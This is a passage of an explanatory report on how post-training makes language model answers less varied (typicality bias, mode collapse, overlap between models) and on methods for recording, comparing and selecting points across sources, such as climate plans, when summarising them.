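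## How training pulls models towards typical answers

Post-training can make a model's most likely answers even more likely, partly because the people who rate answers tend to prefer familiar text. In tests with open-ended questions, post-trained models repeat themselves, give answers similar to other models', and rarely mention less common ideas. Whether the same effect makes summaries of different sources alike is much less certain, because most of these tests didn't give the models a source.

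### Why familiar text earns higher ratings

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes mode collapse largely to typicality bias, the tendency of people who rate answers to prefer familiar text. Psychologists have found that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that they judge text that is easy to read to be truer and better. Developers often use people's ratings to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so if raters favour familiar text, the language model learns to write it.

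Testing this idea requires a measure of familiarity that doesn't depend on the raters. *Verbalized Sampling* uses the probability that a base model assigns to a text, since base models learn what text usually looks like. It compares 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, but raters tended to give the more probable one a higher helpfulness rating. The effect was far too strong to be due to chance, and it appeared with both base models tested.

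Some of the measured bias may be sound judgement, however. When two answers are equally correct, the more probable one may still be clearer or better organised, and so more helpful.

### How a mild preference narrows the answers

Zhang and colleagues model the reward for an answer y as its true quality plus a bonus for familiarity:

reward(y) = quality(y) + α × log p(y)

Here p(y) is the base model's probability of giving that answer, and α is the strength of the typicality bias. Training looks for answers with high rewards but penalises the model for moving too far from the base model, and a number β sets the size of the penalty. The best solution gives each answer a new probability q(y):

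q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(reward(y) / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the results to add up to 1. Substituting the first formula into the second turns the familiarity bonus into an extra power of p(y):

q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(y) / β)

When several answers are equally good, the quality term is the same for all of them and cancels out. Training then raises the base model's probabilities for these answers to a power and rescales them. The power is above 1 whenever raters have any typicality bias.

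Suppose someone asks how a coastal city should respond to climate change, and the base model gives three equally good answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α equals β, the power is 2. Squaring the probabilities and dividing by the total changes them to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. If β is a quarter of α, the power is 5, and the first answer's probability rises to about 0.92.

| Answer | Base model | Power of 2 | Power of 5 |
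|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Public transport | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| A sea wall | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The HelpSteer test supports the direction of this effect but doesn't give the exponent for any real model. The exponent depends on β, and the researchers measured familiarity per token, while the formula uses the probability of a whole answer.

A large enough difference in quality can also outweigh the bias. With a power of 2, the model would give the sea wall as often as renewable energy if the sea wall's quality were about 1.8β higher. Typicality bias therefore matters most when raters see little difference in quality, as with jokes. It could also matter for summaries if raters don't check them closely against the source, because a generic summary may then seem as good as a specific one.

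### Asking for several answers and their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called Verbalized Sampling, which needs no retraining. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. The most likely response is then a varied set rather than a single, very typical joke. In creative writing, the method produced responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests.

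Much of that gain comes from simply asking for five answers. The table shows average diversity scores, which are 100% minus the average embedding similarity between answers.

| Task | One answer per request | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |

Asking for five answers without probabilities produced 59% to 89% of the improvement, depending on the task. Users can increase variety further by asking only for answers below a certain probability. The basic version of the method slightly reduced the quality of smaller models' poems, while larger models gained more variety and lost less quality.

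This may work partly because models can describe a range of answers better than they can produce it one answer at a time. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. They also had the model answer 100 opinion-survey questions as 100 different people, then compared its answers with those of real Americans. The error, measured by total variation distance (0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap), was 0.46 when the model played each person separately and 0.22 when it estimated the spread of answers directly.

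Verbalized Sampling suits brainstorming better than summarising. Someone looking for a café name wants many different ideas and can discard the bad ones, but someone who needs a summary of plan A wants that plan's most important points. Given five versions, the user would have to work out which one represents the plan best. Asking for improbable versions would be riskier still, since some summaries are improbable because they are wrong. The method also adds variety among answers to one request, not among summaries of different sources. Zhang and colleagues did not test it on summarising.

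### Narrowing at other stages of training

Raters' preferences can't be the only cause of mode collapse, because models' answers also become less varied when developers train them on example answers. Jang and colleagues asked models to make random choices with stated probabilities, such as choosing option A 70% of the time, and measured the error in the same way. The average error rose at each stage of training for OLMo-2, a model whose developers have released every stage.

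| Stage of OLMo-2 | Average error |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.24 |
| After training on example answers | 0.32 |
| After training on preferences | 0.41 |
| After training on tasks with checkable answers | 0.44 |

The preference stage accounts for less than half of the total increase. The error also rose in Mistral 7B, from 0.20 to 0.45, although its developers describe training on examples but none on human ratings. More training doesn't always raise the error, since a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on code did slightly better than its base model. Choosing options at random is a very artificial task, but the comparison is useful because the right answer is known exactly.

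Training on examples can also make a model more varied. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) fine-tuned four small post-trained models on people's survey answers and solutions to programming problems. For each prompt, they divided the average similarity between two of a model's answers by the average similarity between two people's answers. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's, and a higher ratio means they are more alike.

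On the surveys, three of the four models started with ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. On the programming problems, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were too varied rather than too repetitive. With enough human examples, the ratios moved towards 1 from both directions. Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on the difference between the two match rates, C:

|C(people) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(people ‖ model)

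KL divergence measures how much worse the model predicts people's answers than the best possible model would. As it approaches zero, the variety in the model's answers must approach the variety in people's answers.

This shows that fine-tuning doesn't have to cause mode collapse, but it doesn't show that ordinary post-training avoids it. The researchers trained their models to reproduce the full range of human answers. Developers usually train models to give answers that people rate highly instead, and collecting more ratings would not remove a bias that the raters share.

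### Which climate solutions gain and lose

Overall diversity scores don't show which ideas disappear. To find out, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (*Narrowing the Horizon*, 2026) asked models for solutions to climate change. They used eight families of open models, each with a small base model, a post-trained model of similar size and a large post-trained one. They also tested four fast commercial models and ClimateGPT, which specialises in climate questions. Each model answered 64 versions of the question 50 times, usually in a single sentence, giving 92,800 answers. They sorted the solutions into 48 topics.

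The base models gave the most varied answers, followed by the small post-trained models and then the large ones. For poverty and homelessness, the researchers compared only the base models and the large post-trained models, and the base models again gave more varied answers.

| Subject | Topics that gained | Topics that lost |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Renewable energy, energy efficiency | Social and political change, alternative economic systems, nuclear energy |
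| Poverty and homelessness | Universal basic income, retraining for work | Landlord reform, pension reform |

The paper's claim that renewable energy is almost 50 times more likely to appear after post-training is based on a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If a small base model mentioned renewable energy in 10% of its answers, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise that share to 83%, which is about eight times as high. The ratio also compares large post-trained models with small base models, so it combines the effects of size and training.

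The losses varied by model. The commercial models mentioned nuclear energy much more often than the smaller post-trained models did, and promoted carbon pricing more, but they mentioned alternative economic systems even less.

Peter and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was to ask the commercial models to brainstorm very different solutions before answering. This made renewable energy less dominant and restored a few mentions of neglected topics, but most answers still left out economic and political change, and clean transport became less common. The second was to use ClimateGPT, which stayed closest to the base models' range of topics but also rarely mentioned alternative economic systems.

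Some of this narrowing may be reasonable. The prompts often asked for the "best" or "most promising" solution, so a model that gives the same one each time may just be consistent. Post-trained models also wrote more concisely, which leaves less room for secondary ideas. But the narrowing is still a problem for someone who relies on a model to survey the options.

### How closely different models agree

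Different models sometimes give identical answers as well as similar ones. Jiang and colleagues found that two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several of the same phrases to describe a collection of phone cases. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared training data, or training on text written by other models, could explain this, but did not test either explanation.

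The researchers also tried min-p sampling, a method of picking tokens that is meant to increase variety. Even then, 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same prompt had a similarity above 0.8. This was part of their case for making models more varied through training instead of relying on users to adjust settings.

Schaeffer and colleagues agree that models repeat themselves but argue that Jiang and colleagues overstated how much. Some repetition remains even against their stricter baseline, described earlier. Jiang and colleagues' pairs of answers passed the 0.8 threshold two to three times as often as pairs expressing different ideas.

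Closer analysis also changes the example of metaphors about time, which cluster mainly around rivers rather than around both rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label answers from 43 of the original models, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. The remaining answers contained many rare comparisons, with no second main idea. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tested.

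Neither group has a human baseline. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, so people might repeat the image as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but abandoned it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

They also showed that users can increase variety by changing the prompt. Across 15 models and 12 subjects, they tried five new wordings, such as asking for a creative metaphor or telling the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. All five made the answers more varied on most measures. Among answers with an identifiable main idea, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% with the most effective wordings.

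But the number of different ideas did not clearly increase. The effective number, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could easily be due to chance. Prompting may therefore have made models use rarer ideas more often without adding many new ones. The researchers did not check whether the new metaphors were good.

### Arguments that people make and models miss

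Longer answers show more clearly which ideas are missing. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared 1,039 essays by people from 195 *New York Times* debates with essays by five models on the same questions. They counted an argument as unique if no other essay in the comparison made substantially the same one. Of the people's main arguments, 65.3% were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'.

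This gap probably overstates the difference. The newspaper invited the human writers, and an editor planning a debate has good reason to choose people who disagree. The researchers also chose one representative argument for each model, so arguments a model made only occasionally didn't count. In longer essays from *Boston Review*, the gap was smaller but still large (78.6% to 18.4%).

Asking each model for a varied set of essays raised the share of unique arguments to between 45% and 82%. A typical model still covered only about half of the arguments people had made in the newspaper debates. Together, the five models covered 98.1% of the arguments made by several people, but 67.8% of those made by only one person. Many of the models' new arguments didn't match anything people had written, so a higher diversity score doesn't show that a model now covers the views it had left out.

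In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models first argued for keeping basic hygiene but giving up on total sterility. When asked for variety, four of the five also discussed why washing hands is important. Only one model argued that religious purification is a search for the sacred, as one human writer had.

Kim and colleagues also found that programs used to judge writing favour common arguments, as typicality bias would predict. Each of the six they tested, including reward models trained on human preferences, rated essays with shared arguments above essays with unique ones in more than half of the debates. For essays by people, the figure ranged from 59% to 75%, although the 59% result was not statistically significant. Some arguments may be common because they are better, but training a model to score well with these programs could still make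 rare arguments rarer.

### Models compared with a web search

A web search offers another baseline, because its results come from many authors. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 prompts per topic. They split the answers into about 70 million claims, grouped claims with the same meaning, and calculated the effective number of different claims:

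D = exp(−Σ pᵢ × ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. If three claims are equally common, D is 3. In the earlier example, D is 2.8 for the base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Squaring and rescaling them lowers D to 2.3.

The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports that every model gave less varied information than the top 40 pages from a Google search. GPT-5, the most diverse model, gave at least 18.7% less. But 40 pages by different authors are a demanding standard for one model. One person who wrote 200 essays on a topic would probably repeat many claims too.

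Wright and colleagues also found that most model families became more diverse over about three years, although larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. The increase over time is a reason not to assume that every new model will be more uniform than the last.

In one condition, the researchers gave the models relevant paragraphs from the top 20 search results, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. This also increased the diversity of claims. Topics about the United States gained more than those about some other countries, because the sources retrieved for them were more varied. Retrieval therefore adds little diversity when the retrieved sources are similar.

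### Why these results may not apply to summaries

Most of these experiments repeat a question without giving the model a source, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. When a model summarises plan A, the plan changes which words are likely. The formula for typicality bias still applies, but to the probabilities that the base model assigns after reading the source. This can make summaries more alike or more different.

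Suppose a model can open its summary of a plan with the net-zero target, public transport or the plan's most distinctive point, and raters consider all three equally good. For each plan, the base model gives its most likely opening a probability of 0.5, the next 0.3 and public transport 0.2. The table shows the chance that the summaries of plans A and B open with the same point, before and after training that squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1.

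| Base model's likeliest opening | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Net zero for both plans | 29% | 44% |
| The sea wall for plan A and the heating network for plan B | 13% | 7% |

Training makes the openings more alike when the base model already favours what the plans share, and more different when it favours what sets the plans apart. Tests that give the model no sources can't show which case is more common.

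The most direct evidence comes from a 2024 experiment on summarising by Kirk and colleagues. Skobelev and colleagues report that, in this experiment, training on human feedback reduced variety both among summaries of the same text and among summaries of different texts. The second result is the relevant one for convergence. It shows that one kind of training made summaries more alike than another did, but it doesn't show that the summaries became more alike than their sources. The effect also depends on the task, since the same experiment found no meaningful loss of variety when models followed general instructions.

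Zhang and colleagues provide weaker evidence from a set of human judgements about pairs of summaries. Five base models were more likely than chance to assign the higher probability to the summary people preferred. This fits typicality bias, but the researchers did not hold quality constant in this test, and a faithful summary may be both better and more probable given the source.

Kim and colleagues gave models a task partway between answering an open question and summarising a text. The models received a human writer's main argument, background and tone, but not the supporting reasons. Even when the writer changed, only 18.4% of a model's supporting reasons were unique, compared with 41.0% of the people's. The writers being compared shared a main argument, so the models had only background and tone to distinguish them. The result shows that models fill gaps with common reasons, but a model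 summarising a full text doesn't need to invent any.

Wright and colleagues' test with retrieved sources is evidence that models do not ignore what they read, but it measured the variety of claims about a topic, not whether answers based on different sources kept those sources' differences. Peter and colleagues suspect that a model's own preferences can persist even when the supplied text contradicts them, but they did not test this.

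The experiments with metaphors, jokes, random numbers and climate advice show what models tend to say when nothing in the prompt points to a particular answer, so they leave open whether post-training also makes summaries of different sources more alike. A direct test would give the base and post-trained versions of one model the same sets of sources, along with a few example summaries so that the base model could do the task. If the post-trained version's summaries were more alike but just as accurate, post-training would be a likely cause of the similarity.

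## Recording what each source says and how much weight it gives it

A comparison can't include differences that nobody noticed, so it helps to make a record of each source before writing it. The record lists the source's key points, with a short quotation for each and any signs of how much weight the source gives it. Models can do much of this work, but they make more mistakes on entries that call for judgement and often fill in entries that should stay empty.

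### State the decision first

The differences that matter depend on what the reader has to decide. Suppose one reader of the three climate plans works for a national government that will fund one of them, and another works for a city that wants to copy a measure. The first needs to know that City B's promise to insulate homes depends on national money. The second may not care about that, but needs to know that City B's ban on gas boilers exempts hospitals. A request to "compare these plans" gives a model no reason to look for either detail.

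Padmakumar, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Setting The Table with Intent*, tested whether telling models the purpose of a comparison improves the headings they choose for it. They took tables comparing several papers from existing research papers and scored how well a model's headings matched the original ones. Including the question each table was meant to answer raised GPT-4o's score from 0.18 to 0.27 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 0.19 to 0.24. The true benefit may be smaller, because the questions, which GPT-4o wrote from the finished tables, may have hinted at the headings.

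### Process one source at a time

Giving each source its own request stops one source from crowding out another. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026) lists ignoring a whole paper among the errors that experts found in answers based on several papers. Balepur, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *MoDS*, tested a system that avoids this by questioning each document separately and building an outline before it writes. For a yes-or-no question such as "Is law school worth it?", it works in five steps:

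1. A search program finds the three most relevant passages in each document, and a model uses them to choose topics, such as costs and jobs.
2. For each topic, a "moderator" model picks the relevant documents and writes a different question for each one.
3. A "speaker" model, which sees passages from only one document, answers with facts that support "yes" and facts that support "no".
4. The system adds these facts to an outline, along with the topic, the question and the document's number.
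5. A model turns the outline into a summary, either all at once or one topic at a time.

The researchers tested MoDS on 290 sets of web pages about controversial questions and 183 sets of sources from Debatepedia, a debating website. Each set had about ten documents. They compared it with eight other methods, including putting all the documents in one request, grouping similar passages, and the two ways of summarising in stages described earlier. GPT-4 wrote all the summaries, with three sentences per topic, and was told to use as many documents as possible. The table shows the share of documents cited in three-topic summaries of the web pages.

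| Method | Whole summary | Average paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| All documents in one request | 52% | 26% |
| Hierarchical merging | 82% | 37% |
| Incremental updating, by topic | 56% | 42% |
| MoDS, one topic at a time | 90% | 61% |

Across both collections, paragraphs by MoDS cited on average 38% more of the documents than those by the next-best method. The mix of "yes" and "no" documents they cited was also 48% closer to an even split and 59% closer to the sources' actual mix. In a separate test, 76 people rated the MoDS summaries as the most balanced and about as readable as the others.

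Questioning each document separately kept many more of them in the outline. For the web pages, the share of documents represented under each topic fell from 79% to 47% when the researchers replaced the individual speakers with one request covering all the documents. Removing only the moderator, so that every speaker answered on every topic, raised the share from 79% to 85%. The moderator mainly saves money, so someone comparing three plans can skip it and ask every question about every plan.

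A summary can cite a document and still leave out what sets it apart. A paragraph that cites 61% of ten documents fits about six of them into three sentences, or about half a sentence each. That is enough to state a position, but it leaves little room for the cost, deadline and conditions of a sea wall. The outline's "yes" and "no" labels were also only about 80% accurate.

### What to record for each key point

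A useful record has a short quotation for each key point, its location, and signs of its priority. Part of the record for plan A might look like this:

| Entry | Sea wall | Buying homes | Involving residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | "The city must complete the sea wall by 2031" | "No owner will have to sell" | "Residents should help to carry out this plan" |
| Location | Page 12 | Page 27 | Page 2 |
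| Money | €180 million | None stated | None stated |
| Deadline | 2031 | None stated | None stated |
| Space | 14 pages | 5 pages | One sentence |
| Order | Second | Third | First |
| Strength of wording | "Must" | "Will" | "Should" |

The signs conflict here. Involving residents comes first, but only because it appears in the mayor's foreword, and it has no budget or deadline. Combining the signs into one score would hide this conflict, so it is better to keep them separate. Money is often the most informative sign, but it can miss firm commitments that cost little. City C's refusal to buy carbon offsets has no budget or deadline, yet it applies even if the city misses its target. Budgets also depend on a city's size, so they show priority best when compared within the same plan.

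The quotation should include any condition or exception, since summaries often drop these. It also needs checking, because models sometimes paraphrase when asked to quote. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research*, 27% of the excerpts from one version of GPT-4o were interpretive summaries rather than quotations. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025), by contrast, checked a sample of quotations and found all of them word for word in the data. An ordinary text search can check each quotation in seconds.

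A person should check the record against the source pages, because asking a model to confirm it is less reliable. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) describes a test in which researchers planted errors in a record and asked a model to find them. The model missed entries the researchers had swapped between sources and gave page numbers for them. It also gave false page numbers for two pieces of random text.

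### Why a list of topics is not enough

Two plans can cover the same topics and still have opposite priorities. Suppose plans D and E both cover only flood protection, heating, public transport and street trees. Their overlap is 4/4 = 1.00, the same as for two identical plans. But plan D gives the most money to flood protection and the least to trees, while plan E does the reverse.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orders agree. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for opposite orders:

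ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of topics, and d is the difference between a topic's ranks in the two plans.

| Topic | Rank in plan D | Rank in plan E | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood protection | 1 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| Heating | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Public transport | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Street trees | 4 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 20, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 20) / (4 × 15) = 1 − 2 = −1. A summary that lists only the topics would describe both plans equally well, even though the cities disagree about what matters most.

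Two plans can have a high correlation but different main priorities. If plan E kept plan D's order but swapped the top two topics, the correlation would be 0.80, even though one city would put floods first and the other heating. Ranks also don't show amounts. Flood protection could come first with 97% of the budget or with 28%, so the record should include the amounts too. The correlation can be calculated only for topics that both plans cover. Plan A's sea wall has no rank in plan B, so the overlap score is still needed.

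### Common headings and each source's own headings

Common headings let a reader compare sources point by point, but they hide anything that doesn't fit them, like the sea wall in the earlier example. Headings devised by a model may also be too broad. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), a model sorted its material into fewer, larger themes than a human analyst did. Each source's own headings preserve its emphasis but are hard to match across sources, since one plan might discuss flooding under "Living with water" and another under "Resilience".

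Health researchers combine the two in a method called best-fit framework synthesis. As *"Best fit" framework synthesis* explains, they first sort the evidence under a ready-made set of themes, then create new themes for whatever is left over. *RAELM* (2026), a study of a method for designing software, used a similar approach to analyse 14 interviews, and 93 of its final 130 labels were not on the starting list. Those 93 labels don't necessarily cover most of the material, because some labels cover much more than others, but the starting list alone would have lost a lot of detail.

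For a comparison that should preserve differences, it is safer to start with each source's own headings:

1. Record each source's key points under its own headings, in its own order.
2. With all the records in view, write a few common headings that suit the decision.
3. Sort the points under the common headings, and keep a separate row for those that don't fit.
4. If a leftover point could affect the decision, check every other source for it.

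A model that starts with common headings looks for material to put under them. If it starts with the source instead, it records the sea wall even if nobody thought to ask about it. The common headings then make the plans comparable, and the final check shows whether a point is really missing from the other plans. No study has tested this order. Reading all the sources together may help slightly with choosing the common headings. In the study by Padmakumar, Chang and colleagues, GPT-4o's headings scored 0.26 when it read all the papers at once and 0.24 when it first drew ideas from each paper separately.

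Headings about priority show the differences between sources better than headings that name a topic, because the entry for each source can be different. Notes under "Largest stated expense" identify the main project in each of the three plans, while notes under "Transport" show what the plans share.

| Common heading | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest stated expense | Sea wall, €180 million | Heating network, €240 million | Street trees, €45 million |
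| Rules for new buildings | No building on land less than 3 metres above sea level | No gas boilers, except in hospitals | Not mentioned |
| Points that fit no other heading | Offer to buy 640 homes | Insulation of 9,000 council homes, if the national government pays half | 60 cooling centres, no carbon offsets |

Whether the points in the last row belong in the finished comparison is a separate choice.

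### Rejected, not mentioned or mentioned in passing

A source that rejects an idea is different from one that mentions it briefly or one that never mentions it. Suppose plan B mentions carbon offsets once, in a list of things other cities have tried.

| Plan | Entry for carbon offsets | Evidence to record |
|---|---|---|
| A | Does not mention them | The words searched for, such as "offset" and "carbon credit" |
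| B | Mentions them in passing | The quotation, and a note that they have no budget or deadline |
| C | Rejects them | The quotation, including "even if the city misses its target" |

Recording a plain "no" for all three would suggest that three cities oppose offsets, when only one does.

Models often fill in entries that should be left empty. For *DTBench*, Guo, Du and colleagues (2026) wrote documents from existing tables, so they knew which values each document contained, and then asked eight models to rebuild the tables. The four best models found 92–96% of the values that the documents stated directly, but when a value was missing, they correctly left the cell empty only 61–66% of the time. Requiring a quotation for every entry except "not mentioned" should catch many invented entries, because a text search will not find their quotations in the source.

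The form itself may encourage guessing. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered open questions about research papers and invented nothing in 75 answers, but they left out details that experts included, such as sample size and the country of a study. GPT-5 was also one of the four best models in *DTBench*, so the same model can invent values when filling in a table and leave them out when writing prose. However, the two studies used very different texts.

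### How accurate the records are

Models record dates and amounts more reliably than purposes and judgements. In *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a small, locally run model got 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers right in medical reports, but did worse on categories and free text. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* (Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues, 2026), four models filled in 22 entries for each of 91 papers. They matched experts' answers on 89–93% of simple entries, such as the year, but on only 3–16% of entries that required judgement or information from several sections.

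The lowest figures exaggerate the problem, because only exact matches counted as correct. For a paper's main result, every model scored 0%, yet 89–98% of the answers were correct in meaning. Most errors were wrong values rather than blanks. The models wrongly wrote "not reported" in only 1–5% of all entries.

People also disagree about what a source says. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5's records of 536 papers with those of human reviewers. GPT-5 received one paper per request and matched the reviewers' final answers 82% of the time on average. Pairs of reviewers had agreed 74% of the time before settling on those answers. GPT-5 matched the final answers less often, 70% of the time, when recording a paper's main purpose, so quoting the budget and deadline is safer than asking a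 model what the source gives the most weight.

Models make more errors on long documents and long forms. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) found in *ExtractBench* that Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages to 27.9% on those of more than 50, and that models often stopped before the end of long lists. Their company sells a competing product, which came first in the test. In an unrelated test also called *ExtractBench*, Ferguson and Pennington (2026) found that no model could produce a valid record for a form with 369 entries. It is therefore best to give a model an 80-page plan in parts, with a short form to fill in for each key point.

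A second reading can correct some mistakes. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) gives an example in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had to extract 12 rows of results from a clinical trial. In a single pass, it made errors in eight rows and left out two. A system that used the same model but went back to the source to correct its first answers got all 12 right. This is one trial, chosen to illustrate the system, but rereading takes little enough work to do for every source.

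Where two models' records disagree can show a person what to check first. Cinar and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 agreed only 49% of the time on the detailed classification of the authors' fields, the entry where GPT-5 was least accurate. Agreement is weaker evidence that an entry is right, since the two models agreed with each other on a paper's main purpose more often than either agreed with the reviewers. A person should therefore check the entries that could change the decision, even where the models agree.

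## Choosing which points go into the comparison

A record of several sources usually has more points than fit in a comparison, and picking the most frequent ones selects the themes that every source shares. Researchers have tested three alternatives. Determinantal point processes pick points that are unlike one another, which helps when merging many overlapping sources. GLIMPSE picks sentences that identify their source, which helps a reader tell a few sources apart. Belief merging reduces conflicting opinions to one verdict on each question in a fixed list. None of these methods sets the right balance between shared and distinctive points. A short calculation shows that summaries stay as alike as their sources if they keep the same proportion of shared points.

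### Points that are unlike one another

A determinantal point process draws a random set of items, with varied sets more likely than repetitive ones. Padmakumar and colleagues used one as the second of three steps in summarising news. A model first broke each article into one-sentence key points that made sense on their own. The process then chose a varied set of points from all the articles together, and the model rewrote the chosen points as a summary.

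The choice depends on a grid of similarity scores, called a kernel matrix, in which every point has a similarity of 1 to itself. The score of a set is the determinant of the part of the grid that covers its points. For two points with a similarity of s, this is:

score = 1 − s²

A point about a sea wall and a point about a flood barrier might have a similarity of 0.9, so the pair scores 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. A sea wall and a heating network might have a similarity of 0.1, so that pair scores 0.99. Geometrically, if each point is an arrow of length 1, the score is the square of the area of the parallelogram the two arrows form, which shrinks to zero as the arrows come to point the same way.

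For three points with pairwise similarities a, b and c, the score is 1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c². The sea wall, the flood barrier and the heating network score about 0.19. Replacing the flood barrier with street trees, which have a similarity of 0.1 to each of the other two points, raises the score to 0.97. One repetition can therefore make the whole set unlikely to be chosen.

The chance of drawing a set is its score divided by the total score of all possible sets. The number of points isn't fixed in advance, so sources that repeat each other tend to produce fewer points. A version of the process that fixes the number is easier to compare with ranking by frequency.

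Suppose this version draws four points from the 18 in the three climate plans, counting repeats. If the three copies of each shared point are identical and all other pairs are completely unlike, no draw can contain two copies of the same point. The four points would include 1.6 shared and 2.4 distinctive ones on average, while ranking by frequency would give three shared and one distinctive. A shared point is still more likely to be drawn than a distinctive one because it has three copies, but it is no longer guaranteed a place.

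A distinctive point isn't guaranteed a place either. In this example the sea wall has only a 26% chance of selection, the same as every other distinctive point, because the process takes no account of importance. Weights can correct this. Padmakumar and colleagues gave each point a weight for its relevance to a user's request, then multiplied every similarity by the weights of the two points involved:

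weighted similarity = weight of point 1 × similarity × weight of point 2

Someone comparing plans could use priority as the weight instead. Giving the sea wall a weight of 3 and every other point a weight of 1 would raise the sea wall's chance of being selected to 76%. Choosing the highest-scoring set rather than drawing one at random would also make the result repeatable.

### How much a varied selection helps

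Padmakumar and colleagues tested the process on the DiverseSumm news stories and measured source coverage. They compared the process with three simpler methods: giving the model all ten articles in one request, having it write from every key point, and having GPT-4o choose the points. The table shows the share of the original questions that could be answered correctly from each summary.

| Model | All articles in one request | Every key point | Points chosen by GPT-4o | Points chosen by the process |
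|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 33% | 35% | 44% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 54% | 57% | 58% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 48% | 57% | 54% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 35% | 34% | 37% |

Asking for differences and allowing plenty of space was not enough. The single request already included instructions to cover only diverse and conflicting information and not to worry about length. GPT-4o's summaries averaged more than 900 words but still answered little more than half of the questions.

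The process had the highest coverage for every model, but it doesn't account for all of the improvement. Claude's coverage rose from 48% to 57% when it wrote from all the key points, before any selection. Its summaries were also longer with the process, averaging 890 words compared with 602 for the single request. The other models' summaries did not change significantly in length.

The comparison with GPT-4o's choice of points better isolates the value of the selection rule. Here the process raised coverage by 0.6 to 5.5 percentage points, and the smallest gain, for GPT-4o itself, was not statistically significant. On the larger set of 100 questions per story, GPT-4o's coverage rose from 54% with its own choice of points to 55% with the process, while GPT-3.5's coverage was the same with either.

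The results also depend on a setting that controls how quickly similarity falls as points become less alike. A narrow setting counts only near-duplicates as similar, while a wide one also counts loosely related points. Claude's coverage was 63% with the narrowest setting tested. With the widest, it was 52%, lower than when Claude wrote from every key point. GPT-4o also did best with the narrowest setting, at 61%, but GPT-3.5 did best with the middle one. For the two stronger models, removing near-duplicates seems to have mattered more than spreading the selection as widely as possible.

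When the researchers fixed the number of points, the method usually beat a random selection of the same size, so the similarity scores helped. When they selected sentences copied from the articles instead of key points, GPT-4o's coverage fell from 58% to 51%, and Llama's from 37% to 29%. Key points work better because they can combine information from several sentences and make sense without the surrounding text.

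When given all the articles in one request, GPT-4o covered the early ones best and Llama the late ones, while GPT-3.5 and Claude were slightly weaker on those in the middle. Selecting key points first improved coverage in every position and reduced these imbalances, which makes sense because a similarity score doesn't depend on where an article appeared in the input.

Selecting points for relevance as well as variety improved coverage when the reader had a particular interest. Padmakumar and colleagues had GPT-4o invent five requests for each story and counted only the questions relevant to each request. GPT-4o covered 64% of these questions with a single prompt, 66% with a varied selection, and 70% when the selection also took relevance into account. For all four models, adding relevance raised coverage by 2 to 4 percentage points over variety alone. This is another reason to identify the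 reader's decision before choosing any points.

All four models date from 2024 or earlier. The gains were smallest for GPT-4o, which did best of the four when given a single request, so a current model might gain less. The experiment covered only news.

### When variety is the wrong aim

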